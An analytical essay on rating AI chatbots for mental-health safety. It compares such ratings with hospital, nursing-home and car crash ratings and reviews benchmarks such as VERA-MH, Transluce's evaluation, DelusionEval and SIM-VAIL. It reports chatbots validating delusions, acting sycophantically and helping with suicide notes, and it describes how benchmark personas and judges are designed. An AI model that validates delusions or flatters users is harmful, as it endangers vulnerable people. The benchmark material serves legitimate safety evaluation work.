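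These residents may have been worse off than if nobody had published the measure, because they still got the drugs and also had a false diagnosis of a serious mental illness on their records. A family looking at the home's star rating would have thought the home had cut its use of sedatives.

In 2023 the government began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses and lowering the star ratings of nursing homes that could not support those diagnoses. In 2025 it announced that it would also use Medicare and Medicaid claims to determine which residents had taken antipsychotics and which really had schizophrenia. It scheduled the new measure to appear on its public website in January 2026, about fourteen years after it first published antipsychotic rates.

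### When ratings have worked

These cases differ most clearly in who collects the data. The Wisconsin researchers used records that hospitals already had to send to the state, though 15% of hospitals in the public report still expected to improve their scores only by changing how they coded cases. Nursing homes had much more control over their data and abused it. An outside rater who runs the same test conversations on every chatbot avoids this problem. If a rating instead used the number of real users a lab's own classifier flags as suicidal, the lab could lower that number by making the classifier less sensitive.

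The effect of ratings also depends on whether a firm can choose whom it serves. Surgeons could decline a patient, while restaurants had no comparable way to raise a grade. If the test uses simulated users, every lab faces the same ones and can't improve its score by choosing among them, but it may still be tempted to turn away real users at risk. The nursing-home case shows the risk of allowing exemptions. If a rater excuses a chatbot's harmful reply because the user said it was for a novel, more conversations may be classified as fiction.

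*Low scorers need a practical way to improve.* Reducing haemorrhage after childbirth is a specific task with known methods, and low-scoring hospitals in Wisconsin took it on. Chatterji and Toffel found the strongest response where improvement was cheap. The Commonwealth Fund's *Publicly Reported Quality-of-Care Measures* reports that when physician groups in Wisconsin later volunteered to publish their results, they said they could act on only some of the measures and had to prioritise. Labs seem well placed to respond, since they can change a chatbot quickly. But I expect them to fix a missing hotline number sooner than a tendency to go along with a delusion over 200 messages, because the hotline number is easier to fix.

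Finally, *competition* appears to help. In *Does Information Matter?* (2011), Grabowski and Town studied an earlier set of nursing-home report cards, which the government introduced in a few states first. The report cards had little effect on average, but homes with more competitors nearby improved more. Competition isn't essential, though. Wisconsin's hospitals improved even though their patients could hardly leave, apparently because the hospitals wanted to protect their reputations. The chatbot market has only a handful of large labs, but their users can leave far more easily than those patients could.

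## Whether people choose products by their safety ratings

Users can easily leave a chatbot, but this puts pressure on a lab only if a bad safety rating makes some of them leave. Asking people whether they would leave is unreliable. In June 2024, 82% of US adults told YouGov that safety ratings were important when buying a car, but 59% were unsure of the government's overall rating of the car they already had.

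### What car buyers say

The answers depend heavily on the question. McCartt and Wells (2010), in *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice*, reported on telephone interviews with 928 US drivers. When interviewers read out a list of factors, 86% of drivers called safety very important. But when the interviewers simply asked what people would look for in a new vehicle, 21% mentioned safety and 43% mentioned fuel economy. More than three-quarters had seen ratings or crash-test results, but only 14% could name the rating of their current vehicle. (Some may have used a rating in the showroom and then forgotten it.)

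Transport for NSW's *Consumers' Perceptions of Vehicle Safety* (2024) describes a survey of 2,008 people in New South Wales, Australia, who had recently bought a car or planned to. Respondents had to pick the three factors that most influenced their choice. Only 7% picked the car's ANCAP rating, the local equivalent of NCAP stars, though 20% picked safety features.

Many of these buyers assumed that cars are generally safe, and 59% thought a driver's skill did more to prevent crashes than the car's safety features. In the American survey, 72% considered themselves better-than-average drivers. Chatbot users may be just as confident that they won't develop delusions, even though most reports of harm from chatbots mention no earlier mental illness.

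Some buyers don't know where to find the ratings. NHTSA's *Monroney Sticker / NCAP Advertising Focus Group Report* (2009) covers discussions with 51 people, all at least somewhat concerned about safety. Most recognised the government's stars but didn't realise they appear on the window sticker of new cars. Many thought dealers decided what to display and would show only a good rating.

There is little data on how car buyers use safety ratings. A National Academies committee that reviewed NHTSA's rollover ratings could not obtain data on how buyers used them. About thirty years after introducing its star ratings, NHTSA acknowledged in its *Supporting Statement*, a plan for further research, that it had never measured how much weight buyers give to each kind of safety information. Its earlier interviews had found mixed reactions to a separate rating for protecting people outside the car. A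 healthy adult choosing a chatbot is in a similar position, since better crisis replies would mostly help other people.

A rating can still matter to people who don't count it among their main reasons for choosing a car. According to a 1996 study by the National Academies, buyers mostly used safety to narrow their options after settling on a type of vehicle. A buyer might then use the ratings to choose between two similar cars, which would affect sales even if the buyer didn't list safety as a top priority.

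### What happened to sales

IIHS surveyed dealers after publishing its first small overlap crash test results. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) compares sales in the week after each announcement with the week before. Volvo dealers sold 41% more of the S60 and 18% more Volvos overall, and Subaru dealers sold 14% more of the Forester. Both models had earned a good grade. Jeep's Patriot earned a poor grade, but its sales fell by only 2%. Although the Patriot is only one car, its result suggests that a company may lose less from ranking at the bottom than it would gain from ranking at the top.

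In September 2013 IIHS published its first ratings of systems that warn of a frontal crash or brake automatically, and it surveyed dealers again. Subaru, Volvo and Cadillac had top-rated systems, Ford had one with a basic rating, and Hyundai had no rated system. All five makes sold fewer cars in the following week, but sales of models with rated systems fell 41% less than Hyundai's. Sales of all models from the other four makes fell only 6% less than Hyundai's.

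One week is a short period, and weekly sales vary with discounts. People in NHTSA's focus groups said they waited for the end of the month, when dealers are trying to meet quotas. Hyundai was also the only comparison, so the end of a Hyundai promotion could have produced the same result. Some people who bought an S60 that August may have been about to buy one anyway.

Interest in a rating seems to last longer than a week. In *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages*, Brumbelow tracked visits to the institute's website after three announcements. Five weeks after two of them, views of the affected cars' pages were still almost 30% above their earlier level. Views had returned to normal five weeks after the third, which introduced headlight ratings. The data do not show whether any of these visitors bought a car, and some were probably looking up one they already owned.

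The most convincing estimate comes from a study of the institute's Top Safety Pick award. IIHS changes the requirements in most years, so a car can gain or lose the award without performing any differently in the tests. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used these changes to separate the award's effect from that of the car's other qualities. In Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. As a check, they tested whether meeting the criteria from earlier years affected current sales, and found no significant effect.

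Dealers and manufacturers advertise the award, so advertising accounts for part of the 11%. That makes little difference to a carmaker deciding whether to earn the award.

The surveys and the sales data are compatible, because a few attentive buyers are enough to produce an effect of this size. If a third of cars had the award, 3.5% of buyers insisted on it, and everyone else ignored it, each model with the award would sell about 11% more than a similar model without it. A chatbot rating might also affect sales even if only one customer in thirty used it, provided those customers brought in revenue.

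### How the format of a rating changes choices

Liu and colleagues found in national sales data that buyers seem to look at the award and ignore the test grades behind it. They point out that the award can mislead, because a car that does extremely well in most tests but badly in one may miss it, while a less safe car that barely passes every test receives it.

To see what a more precise rating would do, the researchers combined crash measurements with records of driver deaths into a continuous score and simulated which cars people would buy. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4% if prices stayed the same, but only 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices, because the less safe cars became cheaper. Keeping a simple badge but giving it to the cars with the best continuous scores cut deaths by 3.8%, about half of the 7.4% reduction.

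The simulation assumes that buyers would respond to a continuous score as strongly as they respond to the badge. But buyers tend to ignore the detailed grades, so they may respond less to a score, and the 7.4% is probably optimistic.

People seem to value a summary, even one with no new facts. In 2007, *U.S. News & World Report* began combining existing car reviews into a single score out of ten. Nagpal and Grewal (2018) estimated in *The Economic Value of Meta-Report Cards* that a brand could charge about $3,560 more if its score rose by one standard deviation, or 0.58 points. The score covers overall quality, so this figure doesn't isolate what buyers would pay for safety. The estimate also depends on how well the statistical model corrects for *U.S. News*'s non-random choice of which cars to rate.

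Summary ratings can also confuse people. NHTSA showed focus groups a sample label with five stars for frontal crashes, four for rollovers and two overall, and many participants could not see how the car had earned only two. A chatbot rater would face a similar problem. Parents are more likely to notice a single grade than separate scores for the 14 behaviours that Transluce tests, but that grade could hide a dangerous weakness in one of them.

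Whatever format a rating takes, the people who use it may not be the ones who most need it. Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone make drivers of cars with the IIHS award about 22% less likely to die. The difference could be larger with chatbots. A cautious adult might check a rating before confiding in a chatbot, but someone who believes the chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission probably won't.

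### Whether users want a chatbot that disagrees with them

Users notice immediately when a chatbot stops agreeing with them, whereas drivers hardly notice a stronger cabin until there is a crash. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, that tested how people react. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

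Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The sycophantic replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one, which suggests that many users can't detect sycophancy without help. But the other chatbot took the opposing side, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism.

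In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated the practical help from sycophantic and neutral chatbots about equally.

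This is closer to an observed choice than a question about future use is, though participants gave up nothing to make it. The remaining 45.4% preferred one of the other two, so a lab with a less sycophantic chatbot would still have many potential customers.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied whether people would approve of an ordinary model more if it were more sycophantic. They gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people use the resulting versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They also tested each version on standard benchmarks.

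| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy after a user pushed back | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

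A lab therefore seems to gain little by making a typical model more sycophantic, but may lose approval by removing the sycophancy it already has. Neither task involved a crisis, and the study could have missed small differences because each version had only about 50 users per task.

What people say they want may differ from what they choose. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. Surveys in which parents or companies say they would use an AI safety label, or switch products because of one, deserve the same caution as the finding that 82% say car ratings matter to them.

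None of these experiments gave people a safety rating before they chose. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found some users reacting this way in online discussions about ChatGPT, complaining that its feedback was meaningless if it approved of everything. But only about 1.29% of the discussions raised this problem of trust, and some users said the validation had helped their mental health. A better test would repeat the experiment with three chatbots, show a safety grade beside each, and record which one people were still using a month later.

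A rating can penalise validation without penalising warmth. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendlier tone made no difference to how right people thought they were. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who feared passing aircraft expresses sympathy for the fear while rejecting the belief. If a rater marked that reply down as validating, labs would have a reason to make their chatbots colder, which users would dislike and which would not make them safer. The rater should penalise agreement with the false belief and give credit for acknowledging the distress.

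### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how attached some users were to GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and flattery, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist called its successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. Users complained again that September, when OpenAI began passing emotionally sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o.

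*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 of the campaign's posts by theme. About 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and another 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. The number of posts shows how strongly the campaigners felt, but it is weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

Few of the campaigners described moving to a rival, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). They demanded rights and accused OpenAI of cruelty. The study attributes this to their seeing GPT-4o as a particular companion that they could not take to another company's service. But people who had quietly left would have had less reason to keep posting, so the campaign is a poor guide to how many customers OpenAI lost.

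The protests weren't a clean test of a safety improvement, because the new models differed in many ways and some people missed GPT-4o for practical reasons. But they show a problem for a rating that penalises validation. A lab that makes its chatbot less validating hears immediately from people who miss the old version and much less from people whose delusions would have grown worse, since they can't know what the change prevented. A rating would have to outweigh complaints from some of the lab's most devoted customers. It might also help the lab resist those complaints, particularly if its rivals had to pass the same test.

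### People who choose for others

A safety rating could protect users in a crisis who never see it, if the people and organisations that choose a chatbot for them use the rating to decide.

Parents already have AI safety ratings from Common Sense Media. The Australian survey gives some reason to expect them to pay attention, since young families were more likely than other car buyers to put safety features among their top three priorities. But parents have much more control over the family car than over a chatbot, which a teenager can open on a phone in private. A rating would probably affect which account a parent sets up for a child more than what an older teenager uses at night.

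*Schools, employers and health systems* could write a minimum score into their contracts, but the best examples of purchasers acting on safety scores come from outside AI. The employers in Madison published the hospital report themselves, and a group of school districts could likewise pay for a test of the chatbots they were considering. Health systems also have clinicians who can read the test conversations and judge whether the score makes sense.

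Insurers have long used car safety ratings, and most US car insurers consider them when setting premiums. A company that insures businesses against claims over their chatbots could offer a discount for a high safety score, but it would first need evidence that chatbots with better scores lead to fewer claims. Car insurers can check their ratings against many years of crashes, while claims over chatbots are still rare and may take years to settle.

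*App stores* could show people a safety rating before they download a chatbot. They already display an age rating for each app, but it relies largely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Nursing home ratings showed that companies can misreport data when they supply it themselves, so an independent grade would be more useful. It would be better for someone other than the app stores to do the grading, since Google runs one of the two largest and also makes Gemini.

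## What tests with simulated users show about chatbots

Rating chatbots for safety requires testing them, and nobody could ethically run those tests on people who are actually suicidal or psychotic. Researchers use simulated users instead, and can repeat each conversation as often as they like. The results could support a public ranking only if the scoring is reliable and different tests rank the same chatbots in roughly the same order.

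### How a test works

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is a good example because its developers at Spring Health, a US mental health company, have published the code. The procedure, explained in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), starts with 100 *personas*, characters played by a second language model. Clinicians chose to have 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The 10 no-risk personas test whether a chatbot wrongly detects risk. Each persona also has an age, a history and a tendency to disclose or hide suicidal thoughts.

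The second model plays each persona in a conversation with the chatbot for up to 30 turns. The simulated user has no script and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. Early simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers changed the instructions to make the messages more natural and to let users leave when they got nothing useful. Many conversations now end with the user giving up in apparent frustration.

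An *automated judge*, a third language model, reads the finished conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious failures first and stops when it finds one, so engineers can see where the chatbot went wrong.

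Finally, clinicians score some conversations to check the judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test. Three clinicians read each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from.

Most current tests follow some version of this procedure. In psychosis-bench, an early test for delusions that Yeung and colleagues published in 2025, many models confirmed the deluded user's beliefs. The test is now mainly of historical interest because labs have replaced most of the models it covered.

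### Transluce's results

Transluce's evaluation, published in August 2026, is the largest of these tests. Its 157 simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult borderline cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Each simulated user talked to each variant about four times, if Transluce spread the conversations evenly.

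The simulated users' behaviour was based partly on real conversations. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Automated judges then scored every simulated conversation for Transluce's 14 behaviours.

The newest models did much better than their predecessors. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed suicide or helped with it. These models also connected people with human support more often.

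The gap between 2% and 36% matters as much to a rater as the improvement does. Two labs could both truthfully say that their chatbots had become much safer, even if one chatbot still reinforced delusions 18 times as often as the other. Nearly all recent models avoid endorsing suicide, so testing for it no longer separates good chatbots from mediocre ones, much as the original offset crash test stopped separating good cars from mediocre ones.

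Most of the remaining failures occur when a model treats the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still write a story about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user, and they sometimes help with farewell notes to relatives. The stories are a grey area, but helping with farewell notes is harder to excuse when the user has already expressed suicidal thoughts.

Fried and Mills add that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A newer model may urge the person to seek support and then supply the note anyway, whereas older models were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. A test that counted only hotline numbers would give the newer reply full marks. Transluce scores the behaviours separately, so it can record both.

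### Whether the app is safer than the API

Most of these tests use the API, and Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the consumer apps, banners aside.

This suggests that the API gives a fair picture of what the model writes, so chatbots could be rated cheaply. It also suggests that the additional safeguards in the labs' apps may make little difference to what the model writes. The comparison covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and other labs may differ. Transluce also had to test the older models through the API alone, because their makers had already removed them from the apps. The improvement from 69–82% to 2–36% may therefore be larger or smaller than the one ordinary users experienced.

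Pop-up crisis banners are a problem for any test that scores crisis referral. VERA-MH ignores them and scores only the text of the reply. Giving full credit for a banner could be too generous, since the reply underneath may still encourage the person to rely on the chatbot. A rater could report results for the reply and the banner separately.

Tests also tend to leave out *memory*, the information that an app carries over from earlier conversations. Each VERA-MH conversation starts without any. Someone who has spent months telling a chatbot about a secret mission may get a different reply from someone who mentions it for the first time, and an API test without that history would not show the difference.

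### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval tests chatbots using messages from real people. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm gave Moore and colleagues transcripts of their conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. From these, the researchers selected 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, because the original chatbot behaved badly in them. At each of the person's messages, the model under test reads everything up to that point and writes the next reply. An automated judge scores the reply, and the test then returns to the original transcript.

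The method captures things that a simulated user might never write. But the tested model's replies cannot change the course of the conversation. Another chatbot has often agreed with the delusion for pages before the tested model first replies, and a careful model might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies, a category that includes endorsing a delusion, 32.3% of the time. The rate rose to 50.3% for the later GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Larger models were not consistently safer, and making models reason for longer before replying had little effect.

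The rate of delusional replies was 86.2% in the original transcripts, but 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same messages. Part of the difference was inevitable, because they had selected the worst stretches, and a second reply to the same message will usually be less bad. But they think features missing from the test, such as the app's system prompt or its memory, may also have contributed. If so, API tests understate the danger of some live products, which is hard to reconcile with Transluce's finding. However, Transluce compared current apps, and most of these transcripts involve an older one.

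### Simulated users who try to make the chatbot fail

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test with 30 simulated users. Each user combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in total.

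The simulated users were told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a mistake. Each conversation ended when the chatbot made one, or after ten turns. The results therefore show where each chatbot is weak, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and much better with mentally healthy users who made the same kinds of request.

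The judge rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except Grok.

One Anthropic model played the users and another was the judge, so the researchers checked for favouritism by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score worsened to 1.9, which they note is still better than GPT-5's 3.02. However, the two figures come from different versions of the test, and the researchers report no retest of the other chatbots. In a separate check, an OpenAI judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with the Anthropic judge's. That makes strong favouritism by the judge unlikely, although it could still favour one company's models slightly.

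The researchers also rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation to make it safer and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, and the effect was still detectable five turns later. A lab that catches the first bad reply may avoid several more, which gives raters a reason to publish where in a conversation each chatbot's replies first became seriously concerning.

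### Newer and smaller tests

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, gave models the history of a single simulated conversation and tested how they responded at different points in it. According to Moore and colleagues, this produced 200 items, which Nicholls's team coded by hand. Hand coding avoids the errors of an automated judge. But a model might do unusually well or badly with one user, so the study is better suited to examining the effect of conversation history than to ranking companies.

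Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DistressBench in October 2026. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. The test covered 25 models, and in about 35% of conversations the model recognised that the user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). That headline is wrong, because 35% is the share of conversations, not chatbots. An average over 25 models also doesn't show which ones to avoid.

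Voss describes a similar result from Vals AI, another testing company, which found safety errors in nearly 30% of conversations with simulated teenagers in September 2026. Some chatbots offered diagnoses, and some stopped recommending crisis support when the teenager rejected it.

OpenAI's MentalHealthBench covers a wider range of conversations. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that most tests have concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday problems such as stress, difficult relationships or caring for someone who is unwell. More than 80 licensed experts helped build the benchmark. *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese news item, reports that it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation. The benchmark is open, so an outside rater could use it to compare companies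 without the conflict of interest OpenAI would have if it published its own ranking.

### Whether the tests rank chatbots alike

The four tests with the most detailed designs differ in almost every respect.

| Test | The user | Amount of testing | Length | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 157 simulated people | Over 50,000 conversations, 77 model variants | About 20 messages on average | 14 behaviours, in suicidal, psychotic and manic crises |
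| VERA-MH | 100 simulated people | 200 conversations recommended per chatbot | Up to 30 turns | Five aspects of responding to suicide risk |
| SIM-VAIL | 30 simulated people who provoke mistakes | 810 conversations, 9 chatbots | Up to 10 turns | 13 kinds of mental health risk |
| DelusionEval | Real messages from 18 people | 589 conversation histories | About 19 messages, with longer histories in a side experiment | 16 behaviours linked to delusions |

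Tests with simulated users agree best on large differences between chatbots. Transluce and SIM-VAIL both found that newer models were generally safer than older ones. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 gave far fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o, but newer models did not always do better. The recent Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies about 70% of the time, more than any other model tested, including GPT-4o. It also had the highest rates of inappropriate closeness to the user and of facilitating harm. An earlier version, Grok 4, came last in SIM-VAIL, and the same company's models are unlikely to have done worst in two such different tests by chance.

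Which chatbot ranks first is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly performed best in SIM-VAIL. In DelusionEval, a later and larger Claude model, Opus 4.7, behaved as if it had a personal relationship with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.4. These are different models from those in SIM-VAIL, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a parent who read in one ranking that Claude was safest, and in another that ChatGPT kept a healthier distance, would reasonably wonder which to believe.

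Even within DelusionEval, the ranking of models depends on which behaviors are scored. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, gave delusional replies 12.8% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.4 at 15.6%. But when a user expressed thoughts of suicide or violence, Qwen discouraged them only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A rating based on delusional replies alone would put Qwen ahead. If the rater averaged the rate of delusional replies with the rate of failing to discourage harm, GPT-5.4 would lead with 26.2% to Qwen's 53.9%, where lower is better.

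### Why the results differ

How chatbots rank depends on which users a test simulates. If most of them plainly state that they want to die, recent chatbots will all score well and only small differences will determine the ranking. Scores will differ more if the users only hint at their distress. The mix of mental health conditions also affects the results. In SIM-VAIL, the Grok models were close to the others with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far more harmful with users who were manic. A test with more manic users would therefore show a bigger gap between Grok and the others, even if no chatbot's behavior changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that leaderboards can mislead unless they specify which users a chatbot fails, and at what point in the conversation.

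Conversation length also affects the results. In SIM-VAIL, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with manic and psychotic users. Voss reports that models in DistressBench became less likely to refer someone to help as conversations got longer. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding earlier messages from the same transcript before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

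Most tests stop after 20 or 30 messages, and even 350 is short compared with a real delusional spiral. The DelusionEval transcripts come from a collection of 391,562 messages, roughly 20,000 for each person. Longer tests cost more because a model has to process the whole history before each reply, and real histories of that length are very hard to anonymise. A ranking based on short conversations could still be useful for people who turn to a chatbot once, on a bad night, but it might be a poor guide for those who talk to one all day.

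*What counts as a good reply* may be the hardest difference between the tests to resolve. Suppose a user says they can't go on, and the chatbot responds warmly and asks directly whether they are thinking of suicide. The chatbot gets credit on VERA-MH for asking, because it should find out how serious the risk is. If the conversation ends there, it would fail a test of whether chatbots refer users to help. A chatbot that immediately gives a hotline number and asks nothing would do well on referral but badly on VERA-MH's measure of confirming risk.

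Reassuring most worried people is kind, but SIM-VAIL counts reassurance as a risk when it helps someone avoid what they fear, as can happen with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Refusals raise a similar problem. Fourteen of DelusionEval's 16 behaviours are things a chatbot should not do, so a model that refused to discuss anything difficult would score very well on those fourteen. Moore and colleagues classified only 5.4% of replies as refusals, so refusals don't explain their results, but a rater would need to watch for them. VERA-MH avoids part of the problem by marking down chatbots that are repetitive or give people no route to help.

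Clinicians could defend each of these choices. A rater can reduce the confusion by reporting separate results for suicide risk, delusions and mania, and explaining which replies it rewards.

### Whether the automated judge can be trusted

Human reviewers could not read 50,000 conversations every time a lab released a model, so a regular rating would have to rely on automated judges. Researchers usually check these judges by comparing their scores with clinicians' scores. They also compare the clinicians' scores with one another, because an automated judge can hardly be expected to match clinicians who disagree.

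VERA-MH has the best figures on agreement between clinicians and an automated judge. Bentley and colleagues used a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the automated judge scored 0.81 with their majority view. Three clinicians rating the same aspect of the same conversation were unanimous about 75% of the time. The choice of language model as judge made little difference.

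However, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on a form with 30 specific items. Clinicians from elsewhere might apply the same form differently or think it has the wrong items. Detailed instructions make judgements more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. For example, two people will nearly always agree on whether a reply contains a hotline number, but that agreement is not a good reason to base a rating on it.

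Agreement was much lower in SIM-VAIL, where 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, while a clinician's and the judge's correlated at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That seems right, but it is a low standard because the clinicians agreed so little with each other. Agreement was higher for whole conversations, where a psychiatrist's ratings agreed with the judge's at 0.73, although the psychiatrist was one of the study's authors. The DelusionEval judge matched the human majority 77.9% of the time, or 0.566 after correcting for chance.

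Errors like these matter less for a ranking if they occur at the same rates for every chatbot. For example, if a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a chatbot that is harmful in 2% of its replies would appear harmful in 11.4%, and one that is harmful in 36% would appear harmful in 35.2%. The gap shrinks from 34 points to about 24, but the order is still right.

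Comparisons between chatbots can mislead if an automated judge treats one chatbot's style more harshly. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies 10% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of those replies but also wrongly flags 10% of the first chatbot's harmless replies and 5% of the second's. Their measured rates would be 17% and 12.5%, so the second would seem safer even though both are equally harmful. Bentley and colleagues noticed during practice rounds that clinicians agreed less about chatbots with longer, more complicated replies. If automated judges have the same difficulty, they could score these chatbots less accurately than ones that write short replies.

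The simulated users need checking too. Clinicians in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% as clearly artificial. Spring Health's clinicians gave the earlier set of VERA-MH users mixed ratings, both for realism and for how well the conversations reflected the intended level of risk. Accurately conveying risk matters more, because if a persona meant to be at high risk doesn't come across that way, a chatbot that misses the danger may have done nothing wrong.

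### How fine a ranking could be

Chance also limits how precisely a test can rank chatbots. VERA-MH's developers recommend two conversations with each persona, or 200 per chatbot. If one chatbot failed in 20% of these and another in 26%, the second might not be less safe, because two equally safe chatbots would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. Chance would not plausibly explain a difference between 2% and 36%.

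Averaging scores over repeated conversations makes them more reliable. In SIM-VAIL, the reliability of the score for a given user and chatbot rose from 0.75 with one conversation to 0.9 with the average of three. However, more conversations with the same 30 simulated users would not show how chatbots treat other kinds of users.

Rare dangerous replies are even harder to measure. A chatbot that gave none in 200 test conversations could give one in up to 1.5% of such conversations. About 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If each of them had one conversation like those in the test, a 1.5% failure rate would affect 18,000 of them. A rater should not describe a chatbot as safe because it gave no dangerous replies in testing, and Moore and colleagues say the same about good scores on DelusionEval.

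The tests therefore look good enough to sort chatbots into a few broad bands for each kind of crisis, but not yet to support a numbered ranking in which the difference between third and fourth place is meaningful. Evidence also suggests that buyers tend to ignore detailed grades, so bands would suit them, as long as the rater keeps separate ratings for each kind of crisis.

### Whether any score predicts harm to real people

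No developer of these tests has reported that a chatbot's score predicts what happens to its users. The researchers checked their judges against the opinions of clinicians, who relied on training and guidelines. VERA-MH's criteria draw on suicide-prevention frameworks and clinical practice, which is a sensible place to start. But much of that guidance is about people helping people, and a question that works well from a counsellor may not work from a chatbot.

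Nobody can yet convert a chatbot's test score into the probability of any outcome for a person, whereas crash testers can check their grades against road deaths.

DelusionEval comes closest, since its messages are from people who came to harm. But it has no transcripts from similar people who talked to the same chatbots and weren't harmed, so it can't show which of the 16 behaviours caused the harm. Endorsing a delusion is an obvious possible cause. Expressing affection might be dangerous, or it might just be common in long conversations with GPT-4o.

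The wider research is no more advanced. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review by Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and others of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but found it still unclear how often sycophancy occurs or how it affects users.

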